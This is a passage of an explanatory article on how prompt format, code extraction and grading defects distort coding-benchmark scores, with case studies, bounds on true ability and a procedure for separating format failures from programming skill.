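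Most published scores are probably unaffected because they come from instruct models answering freely through a chat template. That setup prevented placeholders on HumanEval, though nobody tested it with this prompt. Small base models are more at risk. LiveCodeBench acknowledges that prompts can affect its results but considers this a minor issue because its rankings mostly match those on HumanEval. Rankings across dozens of models could mostly match even if one small model had failed 14 problems because of a comment.

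### Correct programs that fail on input or output

A grading defect can also make a harness fail a program that it extracted correctly. *GVS5H* (2026), a study of a method for organising a model's work on coding problems, found two such defects in LiveCodeBench.

One concerned standard input. The harness ran each program inside its own process and replaced standard input with an imitation. This invented program reads a count from the first line and a list of numbers from the second:

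```python
import sys
n = int(sys.stdin.buffer.readline())
numbers = sys.stdin.buffer.readline().split()
```

In the imitation, `buffer.readline()` returned the first line every time, so `numbers` would contain the count instead of the list. Any program that read several lines this way failed, even if its algorithm was correct. Many contest programs read all the input at once with `sys.stdin.buffer.read().split()`. That call worked, which helps explain why the defect went unnoticed.

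The other defect was in the answer keys. LiveCodeBench compares a program's output with one stored answer, character by character, but some problems accept several answers. The benchmark's list of errors includes eleven earlier problems of this kind, and *GVS5H* found more.

To correct the scores, the researchers reran the same programs in a separate process and accepted any valid answer. They did not ask the models for new code, so every change in the scores came from the grading. The answer keys affected some models more, while the simulated standard input affected others more, so correcting the scores can change the gaps between models as well as raise every score.

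In *Where Do LLMs Still Struggle?*, Sharifloo, Heydari and colleagues (2025) checked the hardest tasks for formatting problems. They gave six models, including Claude Sonnet 4, GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3, one attempt at each of 865 tasks from four benchmarks. They then read the code and the failed tests for the 114 tasks that no model solved. They classified a failure as a "formatting mistake" when the algorithm was correct but failed because of strict input or output requirements.

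| Benchmark | Tasks | Failed by all six models | Formatting mistakes |
|---|---|---|---|
| HumanEval | 164 | 1 | 0 |
| MBPP | 378 | 2 | 0 |
| LiveCodeBench | 175 | 35 | 10 |
| BigCodeBench-Hard | 148 | 76 | 32 |

In one example, problem 3736 of LiveCodeBench, the tests expected a string in quotation marks, such as `"23"`, but the models' programs returned the digits without the quotation marks. The mistake is in what the program returns, so extracting the code better would not help.

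Some of the 42 failures counted under format may also have had other causes. Each model wrote a different program, so a task could have several kinds of mistake, and the counts for BigCodeBench-Hard add up to 118 over 76 tasks. The zeros for HumanEval and MBPP are weak evidence because the analysis included only three tasks from those benchmarks. The analysis also left out every task that at least one model solved, so the table cannot show how often a single model loses a point because of format.

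Errors in the benchmarks may cause some of the failures. Sharifloo and colleagues describe BigCodeBench-Hard tasks whose tests require particular column names in a data file that the prompt never mentions. When six models from different developers all fail in the same way, it makes sense to check the task's wording and answer key before examining the models. Reading the code can suggest that format caused a failure, but a stronger check is to correct only the format, for example by adding the missing quotation marks, and run the tests again.

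### Broken code that looked like an extraction error

*Impossible Code, Barely Changed Score* describes a failure that came from the replies, although the harness was the obvious thing to suspect. The relevant part of the study concerns how much of the code was valid Python, regardless of the verdict from the language model that judged it.

The study compares Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct with two versions of it that were trained further to write code. One version was rewarded for passing tests, and the other for answers that a larger language model judged correct. An earlier run had saved 32 answers from each model to each of 421 problems from HumanEval and MBPP. The replay generated 128 new answers per problem from the released model files, on different hardware. The table gives the share of answers that Python could parse as a valid program, without running them.

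| Model | First run | Replay |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 99.61% | 99.60% |
| Trained with tests | 99.58% | 36.96% |
| Trained with a judge | 99.58% | 33.10% |

A fall from over 99% to 33% without any known change to the model looks like the result of an extraction error. Output format alone had caused similar falls for GPT-4 in 2023 and for Mixtral in code translation.

The prompt asked for the solution in a single fenced block, and the harness took the last block in each reply. That rule would fail if a model wrote its program first and ended with, say, a block of sample output. The study therefore applied two other rules to the same replies from the judge-trained model:

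| What the parser received | Share that parsed |
|---|---|
| The last fenced block | 33.10% |
| Any fenced block (one valid block is enough) | 33.12% |
| The whole reply | 0.04% |

Accepting any block recovered only about 11 of the 53,888 answers. The figure for whole replies rules out unfenced programs, since those would have parsed as they stood. Unfenced programs were CodeLlama's problem in the translation study. Only 222 replies had more than 40 characters outside the fenced blocks, so there was little stray text to interfere with extraction.

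The original model serves as a control. It answered the same problems through the same harness, and 99.60% of its code parsed under both the last-block and any-block rules. This shows that the extraction worked in general. It could still have failed on the trained models, which might have learned to present code differently, so comparing the rules on their replies was also necessary.

The errors themselves are the most direct evidence. Of the judge-trained model's 36,051 invalid answers, 35,562 (98.6%) had a closing bracket that matched no opening bracket or was of the wrong type. This is one of the study's examples:

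```python
for i in range(1, len(numbers))):
```

The line needs two closing brackets and has three. Faulty extraction usually cuts code off, leaves prose in it or picks the wrong block. None of these would add a bracket to the end of an otherwise normal line, so the code was already broken in the replies. A reply that hit the length limit would more likely leave a bracket open, and only one invalid answer did that.

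### What remained unexplained

Ruling out extraction does not establish that training had damaged the models' ability to write code. The saved answers from the first run were almost all valid, and the study could not confirm that the model files were the same in both runs because nobody had kept checksums, which would reveal any change to a file. Nobody had recorded the first run's chat template or tokenizer (the component that converts text to tokens and back) either. A corrupted file, a different template or a tokenizer fault could have caused the failure. The original model came from a public source and the trained ones from local folders, so a fault in loading the local files could have affected only the trained models.

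The test results also suggest that surplus brackets caused most of the drop in the trained models' pass rates. With one attempt per problem, 33.74% of the original model's answers passed the tests, compared with 12.39% for the test-trained model and 11.42% for the judge-trained one. But among the answers that parsed, the pass rates were almost identical, at 33.9%, 33.5% and 34.5%. Apart from the brackets, the trained models may have been coding about as well as before. The comparison is rough, because the judge-trained model's valid answers were shorter than its invalid ones (median 181 characters against 298) and may have been for easier problems. It gave no valid answer for 105 of the 421 problems. Deleting the surplus brackets and running the tests again would be a better check.

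Apart from any effect of brackets, all three pass rates are low because the study's MBPP prompts did not name the function that the tests would call, so a correct function with another name failed. When the original model generated new answers in a separate run with the names added to the prompts, the share of MBPP problems that it solved at least once in 128 attempts rose from 12.45% to 79.38%.

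## Measuring format and coding ability separately

In the cases from 2023 to 2026, the failure arose in the prompt, the model's habits, the extraction step or the edit tool. The table compares the score under the original evaluation with the score after someone changed the part at fault.

| Case | Where the failure arose | Before and after | Did the ranking change? | Failures caused by the remedy |
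|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, June 2023 | Model added fences, harness had no extraction | 10% → 70% | Yes, the June version moved from below the March version to above it | None reported |
| Translation, 11 models | Extraction and prompt | Average 4.92% → 31.92% | Yes, two models rose from 0% to the top | Mixtral fell from 35.60% to 0% |
| Translation, 8 models | Extraction | Average 13.89% → 21.20% | Yes, Codestral overtook Dolphin-Mixtral | No model's score fell |
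| Long refactorings, GPT-4 Turbo | Edit format and omitted code | 20% → 61% | Yes, narrowly: it overtook the older GPT-4 | Not reported |
| Planted bugs, Grok Code Fast 1 | Edit format | 6.7% → 68.3% | In a small retest, the top two models swapped places in Python | Scores fell in five of the retest's nine comparisons |
| HumanEval placeholders, Coder-1.5B | Model, under a completion prompt | 42.7% → 50.0% | A few models swapped places | 2 tasks (22 across 21 models) |
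| Placeholder line in LiveCodeBench | Prompt | 20.9 points gained | Not reported | Not reported |
| Surplus brackets | The code itself | 33.10% → 33.12% of answers parsed | No | None |

Scores changed most when the model had already written a correct program or could already produce the fix. In these cases, a single repeated formatting error, such as adding a code fence, can make the model fail almost every task, so several starting scores are near zero.

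In Zhang and colleagues' results, the placeholder ban reversed the order of four pairs among the 21 models on HumanEval. The instruct version of Coder-1.5B trailed the base version of Coder-7B by 97 problems to 100 without the ban and led by 106 to 103 with it. Two of the other pairs had been one problem apart before the ban. In the fourth pair, GrammarCoder gained 35 problems and overtook Qwen3.5-0.8B.

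These cases are a poor guide to how much format affects scores in a typical benchmark. Most became known because a score looked suspicious or a change had a striking effect, and researchers have less reason to write up evaluations where format made no difference.

### Bounds on the share of correct programs

Suppose a harness gives zero to every reply it cannot use. Let u be the share of usable replies, in which the model's program reaches the tests intact, and r the pass rate among them. The score S is then

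$$S = u \times r$$

A model with 80% usable replies, 75% of which pass, scores 60%. A model with 60% usable replies, all of which pass, gets the same score, so the score alone cannot distinguish the two.

Some of the unusable replies may also contain correct programs. If x is the share that do, the share of all replies with a correct program is

$$C = ur + (1-u)x$$

The harness never tested those programs, so x could be anything from 0 to 1. This gives a lower and an upper bound:

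$$S \le C \le S + (1-u)$$

The lower bound is the score if every unusable reply was wrong, and the upper bound is the score if every one was right. The difference between them is the share of replies that were unusable.

Macedo and colleagues' translation results give an example, with the match success rate approximating u. With the vanilla prompt and the regular expression, WizardCoder Python 34B had a match rate of 28.48% and a score of 15.42%. Its pass rate among matched replies was therefore 15.42 / 28.48, or 54.1%. The other 71.52% of its replies were unusable, so the upper bound is 15.42 + 71.52 = 86.94%.

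| Model | u | S | r | Bounds on C | Score with the controlled prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| WizardCoder Python 34B | 28.48% | 15.42% | 54.1% | 15.4–86.9% | 43.85% |
| WizardCoder Python 13B | 71.28% | 27.64% | 38.8% | 27.6–56.4% | 36.20% |
| Magicoder-S-CL 7B | 99.35% | 43.12% | 43.4% | 43.1–43.8% | 43.30% |
| CodeLlama Instruct 13B | 0.68% | 0% | 0% | 0–99.3% | 38.12% |

Magicoder's score is almost exact, while CodeLlama's is almost uninformative. The range for WizardCoder Python 34B includes all of Magicoder's, so which of the two translates better cannot be determined from these replies.

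CodeLlama scored 18.51% when its whole replies went to the compiler, so at least that share of them contained a program that passed. A second extractor can raise this lower bound.

Repairing the format of a random sample of unusable replies and then testing them narrows the range of possible values for C, the pass rate with format failures repaired, from both sides. WizardCoder Python 34B had about 2,730 unusable replies. A sample of 100 would give x, the share of unusable replies that pass once repaired, to within about 10 percentage points. That would give C to within about 7 points, shrinking its range from 72 points to 14.

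The lower bound fails if wrong programs pass, which is possible here because each translation had only one test. The upper bound fails if u includes replies whose programs never reached the tests. For example, the regular expression matched 60.4% of Mixtral's replies to the controlled prompt, and using that share as u gives an upper bound of 39.6%. But the matched text was usually not the program, so the true usable share was close to zero and the correct upper bound was close to 100%.

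The bounds also cover only programs already in the replies, so researchers need new replies to learn what a model would have written without a placeholder. Coder-1.5B would have scored at most 77% on HumanEval if it had solved every problem on which it wrote a placeholder comment, and it scored 50.0% with the ban.

### When harder tasks have more format failures

A simpler method is to report r, the pass rate among usable replies, as the model's ability. This assumes that the unusable replies would have passed at the same rate. *LLMs Are Biased Towards Output Formats!* (Do, Nguyen and colleagues, 2024) uses this method to compare 15 output formats on non-coding tasks such as question answering. It divides each score by the share of replies that follow the format, which gives r.

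The method misleads when harder tasks also produce more format failures. In this invented example, a model answers 50 easy and 50 hard tasks, and 40 of its replies to the hard tasks are unusable:

| | Easy tasks | Hard tasks | All tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct programs written | 45 | 15 | 60 |
| Usable replies | 50 | 10 | 60 |
| Passed | 45 | 3 | 48 |

The score is 48% and the true share of correct programs is 60%, but the pass rate among usable replies is 48 / 60, or 80%. Judged by the pass rate among usable replies, a second model with 66 correct programs and no format failures would look worse than the first, although it wrote more correct programs.

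This pattern is likely in practice. Harder tasks tend to need longer replies, which are more likely to hit a length limit. GPT-4 Turbo left code out of the exercises with the most code, and the HumanEval problems on which models wrote placeholders were harder than average. In Macedo and colleagues' data, r is higher than the controlled-prompt score for seven of the ten models other than Mixtral, by as much as 11.7 points. The prompts differ, so selection may not explain the whole gap.

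Do and colleagues add a condition for when their estimate is reliable. In the notation used here, it is

$$u \ge \frac{1}{1 + n\left(\frac{\varepsilon}{v\sigma}\right)^2}$$

where n is the number of tasks, ε the acceptable margin of error, σ the standard deviation of the results and v about 1.96 for 95% confidence. This is the usual sample-size rule for a random sample from a finite set, so it treats the usable replies as if chance had selected them. With a margin of five points, HumanEval would need up to 70% usable replies. The 3,820 translations need only about 9%, which WizardCoder Python 34B easily exceeds. Its estimate of 54.1% is still ten points above its controlled-prompt score. More tasks reduce random error but do not correct for which replies are usable.

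It helps to calculate a separate pass rate for each difficulty level and weight it by the number of tasks at that level. In the invented example, 90% of the usable replies to easy tasks pass and 30% of those to hard tasks do, which gives the correct average of 60%. Researchers can estimate difficulty from other models' results, but format failures may still be more common on the hardest tasks within each level.

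### Four evaluations that treat format separately

Hajali and Budvytis generalized their approach to HumanEval into a method called "half-shot" evaluation. It adds a format instruction to the benchmark's prompt, extracts the code with a matching parser, and tests only that code. The added instruction gives no help with the problem. The name contrasts the method with zero-shot evaluation, in which the model receives only the benchmark's prompt.

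If the tests are sound, a half-shot score is a lower bound on the share of correct programs in the replies, because a correct program that the parser misses still counts as a failure. The method is therefore neither an unbiased estimate of coding ability nor a way to establish an upper bound, though Hajali and Budvytis describe it as both.

Controlling the format helped in interpreting a later experiment, in which GPT-3.5 was told to replace common Python functions such as `len` with hand-written equivalents. Its score on 69 problems it had previously solved fell to 75.3%. None of the new failures was a syntax error, so formatting is an unlikely cause.

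BigCodeBench, a benchmark of 1,140 Python tasks that use 139 libraries, corrects for one format failure. Hugging Face's *BigCodeBench* (2024) explains that models often omit import statements and constants that appear in the long prompts, which it calls "model laziness". For example, one prompt imports two libraries and sets `AGE_RANGE = (22, 60)` above the function. If the reply starts at the function definition and uses `AGE_RANGE`, the program fails with a name error. To compute "calibrated" pass@1, the benchmark adds the missing setup before running the tests.

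The repair is reasonable for a completion task, because the missing lines are already in the file the model is completing. It would overstate the model's performance for a chat user who runs the reply on its own. Other harnesses handle the problem differently. EvalScope has an option that puts the original code prompt before the solution, while the prompt in Inspect Evals' *BigCodeBench* instructs the model to include the imports.

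The BigCodeBench leaderboard ranks models by calibrated score. It also marks which models were tested in a chat setting and which were tested without prefilling. Prefilling means that the harness writes the start of the model's reply. The software can save the cleaned code with or without calibration, so researchers can calculate calibrated and uncalibrated scores from the same replies.

Researchers can also leave format failures in the score if they report how often they occur. In *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) studied long tasks made up of easy steps. The model looked up numbers in a list and kept a running total, which it had to return between answer tags after every turn. They recorded a format failure if the tags were missing or did not contain a valid whole number.

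In most runs, about 10% of the replies were format failures. That is too few to explain the main result, as even the best of the models tested without reasoning got fewer than half of the tasks right after 15 turns. Qwen3-8B failed more often because it wrote the whole sum inside the tags, as in `39 + 51 = 90`. A lenient parser could have accepted the 90, but it would have given the model credit for an answer that broke the experiment's rule against written calculations. Sinha and colleagues count format failures as a limitation of the model.

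Ahmed, Zaman and colleagues (2025), in *Do LLMs Know They're Being Tested?*, scored format and content separately. They asked GPT-OSS-20B to fix code and checked whether it returned only the required block, whether the fix contained the expected patterns, and whether it did both. Wording the prompt like an exam improved the format score but not the content score. They tested only one model and never ran the code, so the experiment is more useful as an example of reporting the scores separately than as a way to judge whether a fix works.

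### A procedure for separating the two

The following steps combine what worked in these cases.

1. Save every raw reply, along with the exact prompt, the chat template, the generation settings, the reason generation stopped and a checksum of the model files. Researchers can then regrade old replies without generating new ones. The cause of the surplus brackets remained uncertain partly because nobody had kept some of these records.

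2. Log each failure by type. Useful types are a reply cut off at the length limit, no code found, invalid syntax, placeholder output, a missing import or helper, an edit that did not apply, a timeout and a wrong result. The log should record every type that fits, since a reply can contain both a placeholder and a wrong algorithm.

3. Read a sample by hand for each model and each type of failure. An average over all models can hide a complete failure of one, as it did with Mixtral. Small samples can also miss problems. If 40 replies from a model contain no format failure, its true rate could still be as high as 7%. The sample should include some passes, in case the extractor repaired the code.

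4. Score the same replies with several extractors, such as the whole reply, the last fenced block and the longest fenced block. If any of them finds a passing program, the reply probably contained one. But each extra candidate gives a wrong program another chance to pass weak tests, so the list should be short and fixed in advance.

5. Rerun the tasks with a controlled prompt that asks for one simple format. The model will write new programs, so a change in the score may not come from format alone. Repeating the original prompt as well shows how much the score varies anyway.

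6. Count rescues and breaks, because the two can cancel out in the score, as they did for Qwen3-8B's instruct version under the ban on all comments.

7. Publish the strict score and the format-controlled score together, with the share of usable replies and the bounds.

Steps 1 to 4 need no new replies, so they take little compute even for a large model. Step 5 at least doubles the compute needed for generation, which can be a lot for coding agents. In that case, running step 5 on a sample of tasks may be enough, because its main purpose is to detect a large effect.

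### Reasons to control for format

The main argument for controlling for format is fairness between models. In Hajali and Budvytis's experiment, GPT-4 led GPT-3.5 by 33.0 points with the bare prompt, 3.7 with a three-word instruction and 14.1 with half-shot evaluation. Someone choosing between the two would see a large or small advantage for GPT-4 depending on the prompt.

Format failures also affect comparisons between methods. Parsel, which breaks a problem into smaller functions, had a reported score of 85.1% on HumanEval. GPT-4 alone scored 67.1% with the bare prompt and 85.4% with a format instruction and a parser. Compared with the bare-prompt score, Parsel would have appeared to add 18 points.

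There may be no neutral format. The controlled prompt in the translation study helped most models but reduced Mixtral's result to zero, and an extractor can favour the models its developers had in mind. Using several extractors reduces this bias without removing it. Other parts of the setup can also distort a comparison. Anthropic writes that, in principle, "every element of the evaluation setup can influence the final score", including hardware and time limits. Format is still worth controlling because its effects can be large and many of them are easy to check using saved replies.

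Controlling for format also matters when researchers compare a model before and after training. Training can teach a model to follow a format, to write better programs, or both, and a single score combines the two. The clearest example in code compares two related models that were trained separately, Mixtral and Dolphin-Mixtral, rather than one model before and after an update. In the 2026 translation study, Dolphin-Mixtral led by 19.9 points when the extractor assumed that the model would continue from an open code fence. With Flexible Extraction, it led by 4.4 points, so more than three-quarters of the original lead came from format.

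A possible example of a single model is DeepSeek-V2-Chat. Hugging Face's *Announcing BigCodeBench-Hard, and More* (2024) reports its scores before and after an update in June 2024, on the same 148 tasks with two kinds of prompt:

| Prompt | Before | After | Extra tasks solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complete a function from a detailed docstring | 15.5% | 32.4% | 25 |
| Write the code from a short request | 21.6% | 25.0% | 5 |

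If the update had only improved the model's coding ability, the two gains should have been more similar. The older version also did worse with the detailed prompt, even though that prompt contained more information. A format problem with completion tasks would explain both. Missing imports are an unlikely cause, because the benchmark restores them. But Hugging Face does not analyse the failures, and the update may instead have made the model better at using long docstrings.

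Learning a format is a real improvement for anyone who needs that format, but it would be a mistake to report it as a gain in programming ability and expect it to carry over to tasks with a different format.

### Objections and replies

The strict score can matter more to users than the controlled one. If a program passes replies straight to an interpreter, a solution inside a code fence will not run, and an agent that cannot write an edit in the required format does not fix the bug. This is a good reason to publish the strict score, and to count format failures against the model when people use the format in practice. The reason is weaker for rules that exist only in a benchmark. For example, a stopping rule from 2021 would delete a helper function, but few users need a model to avoid defining one. Developers can also adapt their software to a model, as Aider does by choosing an edit format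 for each one.

Lenient extraction can also turn an incorrect program into a correct one, for example by fixing its indentation. To address this, researchers can separate selecting code from changing it, and report any passes that depend on a change. They can also test the extractor by giving it programs with known faults. If any of them pass, the extractor is repairing code.

The most serious objection to controlled prompts is that a required format may make the model's answers worse. Fan (2026) tested this in *Capacity, Not Format* with 100 hard competition mathematics problems. In one prompt, Fan asked for ordinary step-by-step reasoning. Another required a long JSON structure with fields for the approach, each step and its verification. A third required the same content in prose, to separate the effect of the format from that of a longer prompt.

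| Model | Ordinary reasoning | Detailed prose | JSON |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 89.3% | 89.0% | 88.7% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 88.7% | 80.7% | 52.5% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 62.3% | 53.7% | 34.3% |

Fan concludes that a format does harm when a model has little spare capacity. But much of Haiku's loss came from truncation, since 49% of its JSON replies reached the limit of 2,048 tokens. With a limit of 8,192, it scored 84.0%. Fan reports no extraction failures, but the harness took the last number in the reply whenever it could not read the JSON, and truncated replies usually contain a number. GPT-4o-mini's result is stronger evidence that the format itself does harm, because none of its replies reached the limit and raising the limit increased its score only to 36%.

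The evidence that strong models are unaffected is weaker. When Fan repeated one of the JSON tests on Sonnet, the model scored 60% and then 63%, compared with 93% originally. Fan attributes this to a change in the provider's service, because Sonnet's scores under the other conditions stayed stable. Fan also cites a 2026 analysis that found no causal effect of format in 43 of 48 scenarios. None of Fan's tasks involved code, so the size of any loss on programming benchmarks is unknown.

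Fan's results suggest how to avoid most of this loss. When the models reasoned freely first and wrote the JSON afterwards, Haiku recovered about 80% of its loss and GPT-4o-mini about 87%. A short JSON format with one field for reasoning did not lower Haiku's score and lowered GPT-4o-mini's by less than a point. A controlled prompt for code can likewise let the model reason freely and require only that the final program be in a fenced block.
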